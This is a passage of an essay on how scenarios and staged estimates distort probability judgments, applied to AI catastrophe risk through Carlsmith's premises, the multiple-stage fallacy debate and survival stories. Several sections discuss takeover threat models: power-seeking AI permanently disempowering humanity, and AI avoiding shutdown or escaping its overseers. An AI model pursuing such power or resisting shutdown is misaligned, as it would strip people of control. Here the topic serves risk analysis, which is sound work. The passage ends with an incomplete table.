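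In July 1982 the same researchers tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating.)

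Any case of invasion and suspension is also a case of suspension, so the two averages can't both be right. But as with the incomplete car diagrams, the inconsistency doesn't show which group was wrong. The group that read about Poland may have answered at least three times too high, or the other group at least three times too low, perhaps because its members overlooked a plausible way for a suspension to come about. Neither event happened, but the probabilities were so small that this doesn't show which group was wrong either.

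Other versions of the test help to show what causes the error. Students put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, but put the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. In another problem, students judged whether it was more probable that a man had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55. Of 115 students, 58% chose the heart attack and the age together. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, the share fell to 29%. So the link between the two facts accounted for much of the error.

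Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause, and that this higher number then raises their estimate of the probability of both. If an invasion of Poland has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension of relations 20% of the time, the probability of both is 0.2%. A forecaster who has just judged that an invasion could well lead to a suspension has the 20% in mind and may not lower it far enough.

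A cause has this effect most strongly when it is plausible but not obvious. The students also ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a smuggler, Mr P. Half of those who read that he "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" ranked this above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who read only that he killed one of his employees. The longer statement excludes killings in revenge or self-defence, but it supplies a motive that readers might not have thought of. A writer of catastrophe scenarios does much the same by explaining why an attacker would want to kill millions of people.

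Tversky and Kahneman still thought a scenario can stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible, or help set bounds on its probability. But they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability.

### Unpacking and support theory

Tversky and Derek Koehler put the effect of descriptions into a formula in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different numbers. If H is the hypothesis a person is judging and A is the alternative, then

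judged P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)],

where s, the support, measures how strong the evidence for a description seems to that person. Unpacking replaces a general description with a list of specific possibilities. It usually increases support, because people don't think of every possibility unprompted, and they give more weight to those that the description names.

Suppose that "an AI catastrophe by 2050" has a support of 1 in a forecaster's mind and "no AI catastrophe by 2050" has a support of 9, so the forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%. A colleague then rewrites the question as "an engineered pandemic, an automated war, the collapse of power grids or any other AI catastrophe". If the list raises the support for catastrophe to 2, the estimate rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If the colleague had instead unpacked the alternative into "progress stalls, governments restrict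 the technology, safeguards hold, attacks fail, or the world avoids catastrophe in some other way", and this had raised its support from 9 to 15, the estimate would have fallen to 1/16, or about 6%. With both lists, it would be 2/17, or about 12%, although the evidence about AI is the same in every case.

Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it. The students showed a similar tendency when they gave a kind of car trouble more weight after the experimenters split its branch. The unpacked description may still give the better estimate, because if the forecaster had forgotten about power grids, the list corrected an omission.

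The formula implies that a person's probabilities for an event and its opposite always sum to one, since the two fractions have the same denominator. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the two numbers sometimes summed to more than one and sometimes to less. A forecaster who gives catastrophe 10% in one interview might give its absence only 80% in another, and an organisation that asks only one of the questions would not notice the inconsistency.

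### What happened when experts imagined more

Consultants sell scenario exercises to companies as a remedy for overconfidence. They ask clients to "stretch their conceptions of the possible", in Tetlock's words (quoted in Econlib, 2006), and then to build full stories of how the world might reach each future. Tetlock tried the technique on the political experts in the study behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had divided them into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes forecast better on ordinary questions.

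*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, describes an exercise on whether Canada would break up. When the experts answered the simple question, their probabilities summed to 1, as they should. Tetlock then divided the outcomes into detailed branches, which combined election results, a referendum in Quebec, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. The probabilities then summed to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes.

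The foxes' open-mindedness seems to have made their forecasts less accurate. Someone who readily sees how each story could come true is likely to give some probability to all of them, while a hedgehog who is sure that Quebec will stay in Canada rejects every branch in which it leaves. The experts then adjusted their numbers to sum to one, but this often didn't bring the foxes back to their original estimates. After branching and adjustment, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

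A later trial gave a better result for scenarios. The Good Judgment Project, a team that included Tetlock, entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the first year the team randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. In scenario training, volunteers learned to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. In probability training, they learned to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and avoid errors such as overconfidence.

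The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table shows average scores from the first year for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Forecasters and time of forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
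|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, people with scenario training did better than untrained people, and people with probability training did better still. The differences were small, and in the last week teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams. Mellers and colleagues dropped scenario training in the second year and kept probability training.

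The trial is consistent with Tetlock's exercise because the volunteers did a different task. Tetlock's experts had to assign a probability to every branch of an elaborate tree, and their main error was giving probabilities that summed to more than one. The scenario course included warnings against this error and against predicting too much change. The course may have helped because of the warnings, the stories or both, but the trial's design doesn't separate their effects.

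The questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers as news came in. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill someone in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as months passed without a death. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One surprise doesn't discredit the training, but a method that improves the average over many questions can still do badly on rare events, which are the ones that matter in work on catastrophe.

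### Bias or noise?

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, reject the view that people judge probability by rules of thumb such as ease of imagining. In their model, people follow probability theory but read their own memories imperfectly. Someone who estimates the chance of rain counts the rainy days they remember and divides by all the days they remember. For each day there is a small chance d of a misreading, which turns a dry day into a wet one or a wet day into a dry one. If the correct proportion is P, the average estimate is

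P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP.

The mistakes don't cancel out when rain is rare, because there are far more dry days to misread as wet than wet days to misread as dry. If d is 5%, the average estimate for an event with a 10% probability is 14%.

Dividing the event makes the overestimate much larger. Suppose an analyst splits it into ten mutually exclusive parts, each with a probability of 1%. The average estimate for each part is 5.9%, so the ten estimates sum to 59%, which is 45 percentage points more than the estimate for the whole. In general, this excess is (n − 1)d for n parts. The model also explains why the estimates for an event and its opposite tend to sum to one. Noise raises the estimate of the smaller probability by as much as it lowers the estimate of the larger.

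Costello and Watts tested the model by looking for combinations of estimates in which the errors should cancel. One such combination adds the probabilities of two events, then subtracts the probability that both happen and the probability that at least one happens. By the rules of probability, the result must be zero. People's estimates of these four probabilities contain systematic errors, but in two experiments the combination averaged very close to zero, which would be a strange coincidence if people ignored those rules.

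Noise can't easily account for everything, though, so both processes may be at work. As long as d is below one half, the formula gives the more probable event the higher average estimate. Random error could make some individuals rank a conjunction above one of its parts, but it shouldn't make a whole group's average estimate higher for the conjunction, as happened in Istanbul. Tetlock's foxes are also hard to explain. In the model, estimates for a complete set of branches add up to more than one by an amount proportional to d. The foxes' excess was 1.09 and the average was 0.58, so the foxes would need an error rate almost twice the average, even though they were the more accurate forecasters on simple questions.

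The remedy for an inflated estimate of catastrophe depends on what inflated it. If a vivid story raised the estimate, a competing story may lower it. A competing story won't correct an error caused by noise, and neither will averaging the answers of more forecasters, because the error remains in the average.

### Corrections

Just telling people about these errors does little good. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reviewed earlier research and found that instruction about biases was the cheapest remedy but the least effective. Giving people a procedure, such as considering the opposite of what they believe, worked better. Over four years of Good Judgment Project tournaments, a course of less than an hour that combined several procedures improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11%.

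One useful procedure is to write a rival story in which the catastrophe doesn't happen. If the scenario has five people using an AI model to engineer a pandemic, the rival story can start with the same people and model, but a laboratory supplier refuses their order, their first culture dies, and one of them goes to the police. It should be about as long as the original, with as many specific causes, and preferably by a different author. It needs events of its own because a story in which nothing happens is hard to write, and if readers struggle to picture safety, the disaster may seem more likely by comparison. Two equally good stories don't make the outcomes equally likely, however, so settling on 50% after reading both would be a mistake.

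The analyst should also make the branches sum to one. It is better to do this by judging catastrophe against no catastrophe first, and then dividing the probability of catastrophe among its branches. In the noise example, this gives catastrophe a probability of 14%, when the right answer is 10%. Scaling all the estimates equally gives 41%, because the ten catastrophe branches came to 59% and the unsplit alternative, no catastrophe, gets an average estimate of 86%, so the total is 145% and every estimate is divided by 1.45. If the branches include a path that the analyst had overlooked, the 14% should rise, but the analyst should say which path it was and how much it added.

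Readers can't rely on remembering what they believed before reading a scenario, so it helps to write down an estimate beforehand and another afterwards. Thomas and colleagues had students report how many caffeinated soft drinks they had in an average week, and later had some of them imagine replacing those drinks with something else. Their average report fell from 9.0 to 4.9, and when they tried to recall their original answer, they gave an average of 6.2. A comparison group that imagined giving up cigarettes went from 8.5 to 8.0, and recalled 8.7. The study measured reports of soft drink consumption, not probability estimates, but someone whose view of AI has changed may also misremember what they used to think.

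If a reader's estimate rises from 2% to 6%, the odds have roughly tripled. To justify that, the reader must have learned a fact that is about three times as likely to be true if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The story's existence is not enough, because an author can invent a frightening story in either case. A fact in the story might be enough, such as the absence of a safeguard the reader had been counting on. A reader who can't point to any such fact should return to the first estimate, as should one whose estimate fell only because the story was clumsy.

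## Putting probabilities on the branches

By the chain rule, the probability of a path to catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the earlier steps. The multiplication is quick, but the conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. Estimates made this way for AI range from under 3% to over 90%.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It examines one kind of disaster, in which people build AI systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended, the systems seek power because it helps with almost any goal, and humanity permanently loses control. Carlsmith set the deadline at 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live until then.

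The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people. They appear in the table as "strategic systems". Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Ten points higher |
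|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 50% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 75% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 50% |
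| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |
| All six | 5.1% | | 12.7% |

A reader can dispute each figure separately. Carlsmith left a 20% chance that the second premise was false because collections of specialised programs might do the work without anyone needing a strategic system. On the third, he thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, whatever the circumstances, because developers select systems for their behaviour and don't directly control their goals. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and he was much less sure how hard that would be. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many faulty systems before anyone used them.

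The fourth premise requires about a trillion dollars of damage, roughly equal to six Hurricane Katrinas. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent that, and smaller incidents would probably have warned them first. But Carlsmith expected the least careful developers to go ahead anyway and put pressure on the others to follow. He thought it far from inevitable that this damage would grow into the loss of all human control, but that a world that had allowed so much damage would be in serious trouble.

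The last column of the table shows how sensitive the result is to the probabilities chosen. Raising every premise's probability by ten points (the last can rise by only five) increases the product from 5.1% to 12.7%, and lowering every one by ten points reduces it to 1.6%. The higher result is almost eight times the lower, yet few people could say confidently whether their probability for the third premise is 40% or 50%. The lowest probabilities matter most, because raising one from 40% to 50% multiplies the product by 1.25, while raising one from 95% to 100% multiplies it by only 1.05. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

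In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the premises. Small increases in all of them could produce the higher estimate, and so could doubling the fifth from 40% to 80%.

Carlsmith invited readers who disagreed with his forecast of AI progress to substitute their own probability for the first premise. Someone who now considers that premise certain and keeps his other figures gets 7.9%, but keeping them is hard to justify. If strategic systems arrive decades before 2070, that is a reason to raise the later figures, because researchers will have had less time to learn how to control such systems and there will be more years before that deadline for something to go wrong.

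If Carlsmith's figures are right, their product is also a lower bound on the risk he wanted to estimate, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases, but admitted he had no principled way to choose the amount.

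### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. *Multiple stage fallacy*, on the online reference site Arbital, lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, so his chance of passing all six was at most 1 in 64, or about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver as later saying of his site's forecasts, "we basically got the Republican race wrong."

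Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of extinction, used the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he describes how someone splits an event into stages, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and gets a small number. Since nearly any event can be split this way, the method can make nearly anything look unlikely, including things that later happen.

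Trump's victory alone doesn't show that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Arbital concedes that a low early estimate may have been reasonable. The stronger evidence against Silver's reasoning came in late March 2016, when Trump had passed four stages and had two left. Silver's figures implied that he then had a 25% chance of the nomination, while betting markets put it at about 75%.

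Yudkowsky identifies three errors that can produce a gap like this. People multiply probabilities that don't take the earlier stages into account, they avoid assigning probabilities close to one, and they treat optional steps as required.

The first error can be large even when every individual number looks sensible. Imagine a candidate whose appeal to voters nobody knows yet. In half of the possible worlds voters like him, and he has a 90% chance at each of four stages. In the other half they don't, and he has a 30% chance at each. His average chance at any one stage is 60%, and multiplying four of these averages gives 0.6^4, or about 13%. The true probability that he passes all four is

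½ × 0.9^4 + ½ × 0.3^4 ≈ 33%.

A forecaster who revises the estimate after each stage gets the same answer from the chain rule. The candidate's chance at the first stage is 60%. If he passes, the odds are now 3 to 1 that voters like him, so his chance at the second stage is 75%. It rises to 84% at the third and 88% at the fourth, and multiplying the four numbers gives 33%. Silver knew the chain rule, but people tend to change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, rather than a Trump who had already surprised everyone four times.

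In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, the New England Complex Systems Institute also objected to the independent coin tosses, pointing out that the other candidates faced difficulties too. If each of the 17 main candidates had to win six coin tosses, their chances would sum to only 27%, although the party was going to nominate somebody.

Taking earlier stages into account can lower the later probabilities as well as raise them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does a trillion dollars of damage, and someone who ignores that event puts the chance of humanity later losing control at 50%. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of both. But if the damage would frighten governments into strict controls, the chance of losing control after it might be only 20%, and the correct figure would be 10%.

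The second error is to lower each probability out of modesty. If ten steps each have a 99% chance, the chance of all ten is about 90%. A forecaster who writes 90% for each step because 99% sounds arrogant gets about 35%. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this. To match the markets in March 2016, a forecaster would have needed about 90% for one of Trump's two remaining stages and 80% for the other, which would have sounded rash at the time. Cautious numbers at every stage can therefore produce a total that is much too low. Someone who wants a low total also has an incentive to keep adding stages.

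The third error is to confuse the probability of one story with the probability of its ending. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to make the fight unnecessary. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of winning enough delegates and a 50% chance of winning at the convention. If Trump needed both, his chance would be 25%. If the convention mattered only when he fell short of a majority, his chance would be 50% plus half of the remaining 50%, or 75%, which matches the markets' figure partly by luck. Yudkowsky, writing before the race was over, didn't think this error had played much part in Silver's forecast, but in this example it changes the estimate by a factor of three.

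### Is it a fallacy?

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid for any number of stages. Yudkowsky objects only to the numbers people put in, or to chains that leave out some ways of reaching the outcome. One reader who replied to his post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" blurs this distinction, because it can mean either making these mistakes or simply dividing an event into stages. Someone can then dismiss an estimate because it has many stages, without finding a wrong number in it.

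In an analysis of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them, Jeff Kaufman listed the things that could go wrong and estimated the chance of each. Yudkowsky called the analysis an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016) pointed out in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made each estimate assuming that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong, and had said so in a footnote. For example, he thought computers were unlikely to be too expensive to simulate his brain, because a society able to scan it would probably have cheap computing.

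On optional steps, he argued that cryonics has one main route to success, and he put the chance of the best-known alternative, reviving the frozen body itself, below 0.1%. He conceded one mistake. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he had corrected this in a later version. He also denied listing stages to reach a low estimate, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided before he began what probability would persuade him to sign up.

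That defence answers most of the charge, but a commenter on Yudkowsky's post saw a remaining problem. Kaufman's estimates implied only about a 3% chance that he would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and popular industry, and that reason would change most of the later probabilities, which concerned reviving him. It is hard to make about 30 estimates while keeping in mind everything that success at the earlier steps would suggest.

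Kaufman also noted that two examples are weak evidence against a whole method, and gave a case where it works. Businesses routinely predict sales by estimating how many customers will get through each step to a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. If 10,000 people visit a website, 2,000 look at an item, 400 put it in a basket and 200 pay, the rates are 20%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to 2%. This example supports multiplying rates more than it supports estimating the risk of catastrophe in stages. The shop measures each rate among the people who reached that step, so its rates are automatically conditional, while Carlsmith had to imagine his conditional probabilities.

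Carlsmith warns that forecasting the conclusion directly, or arguing from very few premises, can hide how many things have to happen. Someone who hears a fluent account of AI taking over may answer "30%" without noticing that they doubt three of its steps. The conjunction fallacy produces this kind of overestimate, and dividing the story into stages is one of the few ways to catch it.

### The 2026 exchange over five stages

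*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, with anything like present methods. In a review of the book, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways humanity might escape and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed.

| Way to escape | Chance that it works | Chance that humanity is still in danger |
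|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligence | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| It alarms people, who shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| It is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The blogger thought even a 2.6% risk was appalling. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works, agreed that it would be but thought the number much too low. He accused the blogger of all three errors Yudkowsky had described. The blogger had anticipated the charge, and answered that he had explicitly assumed the earlier stages failed and that people can err in either direction.

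Harms replied that stating the assumption is not enough. Anyone estimating the third row must suppose that ordinary training has already failed to make the system safe. But the blogger was optimistic about that row partly because developers can shape what a system wants through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good behaviour. That is a large part of ordinary training, so he had counted the same reason for optimism twice. Harms suggested merging the third row with the one for ordinary training. The blogger's figures imply a 91% chance that at least one of the two approaches works, and a person asked directly whether researchers will make superintelligence safe might hesitate to give so high a number.

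The overlap makes a large difference to the final figure. If better methods always failed wherever ordinary training had failed, the third row would offer no protection, and the figure would be 8.6% instead of 2.6%. The right figure is presumably somewhere between the two, depending on why training would fail. If the cause is a fault in one company's procedure, better methods could well work, but if nobody understands how to give a machine goals, most of the alternatives will probably fail too.

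Harms also divided the fourth row. For a shutdown to save humanity, the AI must do something frightening, people must notice, they must unite to stop it, they must win, and they must then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five happening is about 33%, not 60%, and the blogger's total rises to 4.4%. Harms was using the blogger's own method to argue against him, but his five steps are open to the same objection as Silver's six, because governments frightened enough to unite against an AI would also be more likely to enforce a ban afterwards.

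The blogger had written that many steps are considerably uncertain if one takes the outside view of each. To show what is wrong with this, Harms imagined someone estimating the chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. That person knows nothing particular about 2093, so they choose 99%, which sounds reasonable, and do the same for every other year. The result is a 63% chance that everyone dies. For a total risk of 5%, the yearly figure would have to be about 99.95%, and hardly anyone has a feeling for the difference between that and 99%. Reluctance to use extreme numbers makes whichever outcome the stages lead to look unlikely, whether that is catastrophe or survival, so it doesn't always favour optimists.

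In the comments on Harms's reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, one reader defended the idea that an argument with many uncertain steps can have an unlikely conclusion. Another thought Harms had read the blogger too narrowly, as meaning one specific training technique when he probably meant current methods in general. Harms accepted that he should have checked. But if the second row covers all current methods, fewer are left for the third, so the worry about double counting gets worse. The remaining disagreement is about how much the failure of one safety method would tell us about the next, and calling the estimate a fallacy doesn't settle it.

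### When one route is enough

Soares thinks humanity survives only if a long list of things goes right. Researchers must solve the technical problem in time, companies must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one, and governments must not wreck the effort. Since any one failure is enough for ruin, he thinks people who multiply steps towards doom have the structure backwards, and he has put the probability of ruin above 90%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a similar concern about Carlsmith's report. The reviewer thinks that asking how humanity might avoid catastrophe, instead of how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, may have biased the estimates downwards.

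Logic alone can't decide between the two structures, because the opposite of "all of these happen" is "at least one of these does not". If catastrophe requires six things, humanity survives if any one of them fails to happen, and by the same logic, if survival requires ten things, missing any one leads to catastrophe. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about the cases in the middle, such as one where companies release powerful systems before anyone has learned to make them safe. On Carlsmith's figures, humanity still has a good chance in that case, because the systems may do limited damage or people may contain them, while on Soares's list, humanity has already missed a requirement. To judge which of them is right, an analyst should study that case rather than the shape of the tree.

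Soares's list is also a chain of stages, so the errors described in Yudkowsky's post can affect it too. If ten requirements are independent and each has an 80% chance of being met, the probability of survival is about 11%. The requirements are unlikely to be independent, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. If half of the possible worlds are competent, with a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, and half are not, with a 65% chance, the average for each requirement is still 80%, but the chance of meeting all ten is about 31%. Soares acknowledges the correlation and says that survival is more likely than the simple product suggests. He remains pessimistic because he thinks the evidence, including governments' response to COVID, shows that we live in one of the less competent worlds.

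The opposite of the multiple-stage error is to list many routes to disaster and add up their probabilities. If five routes each have a 10% chance, the total chance of disaster depends on how the routes are related.

| Relation between the five routes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 50% |
| They are independent | 41% |
| All need the same condition, which has a 20% chance, and each then has an independent 50% chance | 19% |
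| They always happen together | 10% |

Simple addition is right only in the first row. The third row, a mixed tree with an AND gate above an OR gate, is often the most realistic for AI. If a pandemic, an attack on power grids and a takeover of weapons systems each require a capable AI that has escaped its overseers, much of their probability comes from that one event. Adding their probabilities counts the escape three times, which makes the total too high. With twelve such routes at 10% each, the total would be 120%.

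Reluctance to use extreme numbers can also make the total probability of catastrophe too high. Suppose a report lists 20 independent routes to extinction, each with a true chance of 0.1%, for a total of about 2%. An author who feels that nobody could be that sure, and so assigns each route 2%, ends up with a total of about 33%. Critics of long chains often miss this error because people rarely write down a probability for each route. Instead, people say that there are many ways for things to go wrong and let the reader conclude that one of them must be likely.

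When a common cause makes the steps of a chain tend to succeed or fail together, the probability of the whole chain is higher than the product of the steps' separate probabilities. The same kind of dependence among alternative routes makes it less likely that at least one of them opens than if they were independent.

Many technologies need both calculations. A disaster from any one AI system may require several safeguards to fail together, but companies will build many systems, and one disaster may be enough. If each of ten systems has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If instead safety methods either work for every system or leave each with an independent 10% risk, and the two cases are equally likely, the first system still has a 5% risk, but the chance of at least one catastrophe among the ten falls to about 33%. Each system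 that works safely is then some evidence that the methods are sound, unless later systems are so much more capable that the old methods stop working.

### A checklist for staged estimates

1. Condition each stage aloud. Before giving a number for Carlsmith's fifth premise, the analyst might say: "It is 2055. Companies have built systems that plan and seek power, nobody has found a good way to prevent it, and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. Do people regain control?" Saying it makes it harder to answer from the point of view of today, when none of this has happened. It also brings in facts that lower the estimate, such as how frightened governments would be by then.

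2. Look for common causes. The analyst should ask whether one unknown fact would move several of the numbers at once. For AI, the difficulty of controlling these systems is an obvious candidate, and so are the speed of progress and the competence of governments. If there is such a fact, it is safer to work through the tree once for each of its possible values and then average the results, weighted by how likely each value is. That is how the candidate with unknown appeal got 33% instead of 13%.

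3. Recompute with fewer stages. Carlsmith did this with three premises. He gave 65% to strategic systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 20% to the dangerous ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to his original 5.1%. Strictly, it should have been at least as high, because the shorter version drops the premise about incentives and so covers every case in the longer one and some others. The difference is too small to matter for numbers this rough, but a gap between 5% and 15% would have shown that some of the stages needed another look.

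4. Estimate the good outcome directly. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 means being about 95% confident that there won't be one, and thought this far too confident. High confidence isn't a mistake in itself, since everyone is rightly more than 95% sure that a given lottery ticket will lose. But the analyst should check that they really hold it. Carlsmith restated his premises in positive form and got about 95%, but he had subtracted each of his earlier numbers from 100%, so the two totals were bound to agree. A better test is to start again from what would have to go right, preferably on another day or with another person, and estimate the chance of no such catastrophe by 2070. If the answer is 75%, the two estimates leave 20 percentage points unaccounted for, and at least one of them is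 wrong.

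## Judging whether a path ends well

Estimating which path events will take differs from estimating where each path leads. Someone may have no idea whether one company or twenty will build the most capable AI systems, and still have good reason to think both futures would end badly, or that both would end well. People tend to merge the two tasks intuitively, so when the path is hard to foresee, they assume the ending is just as uncertain.

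An analyst calculates the total probability of catastrophe by multiplying the chance of each path by the chance of catastrophe on that path, then adding the results. Suppose that a single company, many rivals or governments might lead AI development, and that the three are equally likely. If catastrophe has a 90% chance in every case, the total is 90%, and learning who will lead wouldn't change it. If the chances are 90%, 50% and 4%, the total is 48%, and learning who will lead could raise the estimate to 90% or lower it to 4%.

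### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too poorly to predict either player's moves, and would guess the same move for both in any position, yet he expects Kasparov to win. In a second example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he expects to reach the airport because the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well and knows the streets. He would predict the same outcome if the friend lived in another district and every turn were different.

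A beginner playing chess against Kasparov can expect to lose without knowing how Kasparov will win. This comparison answers a common objection to arguments for doom, that nobody can say exactly how an AI would defeat humanity. If the comparison holds, it supports claims like the one in *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods.

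The comparison holds only if most paths lead to the same ending, and something must make them do so. In a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine, in which the ball bounces unpredictably but always ends up at the bottom. Because the table slopes, anyone who knew the chance of each bounce could work out that the ball must fall. Knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict that he wins, because he chooses every move to win. Someone who predicts that an AI will steer towards disaster therefore needs evidence about its goals, while someone who predicts that economic competition will push the world there needs evidence about the strength of the push.

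In chess, the rules supply most of this evidence. Everyone knows what Kasparov wants, and one player's win is the other's loss. When the goal is unknown, we can't predict the outcome from skill alone. A skilled driver will probably reach her destination, but a passenger who doesn't know the destination can't say where the trip will end. The usual argument that an AI's success would be humanity's loss relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals make the same intermediate aims useful, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) treat it as one reason to expect powerful AI systems to come into conflict with people.

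Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the thesis leaves open how much power a system would seek and what it would give up to get it. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but more is not always better for him. The argument for human destruction needs the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, a system's best plan is to seek power even if this destroys humanity. Svarc also points out that states have had conflicting goals for centuries without wiping one another out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that deterrence helps keep the peace between states, and that it requires the two sides to be roughly comparable in strength. This is a good reason to think that people couldn't deter a vastly more powerful AI, but it doesn't show that the AI would want to destroy them.

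The starting position also matters. Kasparov could not win if he started with only his king. An AI system starts with whatever access to money, machines and networks people have given it, which differs between paths. The chess example shows that a prediction can be sound without a list of moves, but the analyst still has to argue, for each path, that the AI's goals conflict with human survival and that it starts with enough to win.

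### Survival stories

An analyst can test the claim that most paths end badly by looking for paths that end well. In a comment on *The Problem*, one reader disputed that doom is clearly the default and began describing futures in which humanity survives. Cappelen and colleagues turn this into a method by listing the ways humanity could survive, estimating how likely each is to fail if the ones before it have failed, and multiplying those probabilities.

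Their time frame is a few thousand years. They count humanity as destroyed if it dies out, if its population falls drastically over thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. A world in which AI systems hold political control but leave people considerable personal freedom counts as survival, although a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe.

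The table lists their four stories and the main difficulty they see in each. The numbers are those of an imaginary "alignment fan", who puts most hope in giving AI systems acceptable goals.

| Survival story | Main difficulty | Chance that it works | Chance that humanity is still in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: science never finds a way to build extremely powerful AI | AI has improved quickly, with great investment behind it | 10% | 90% |
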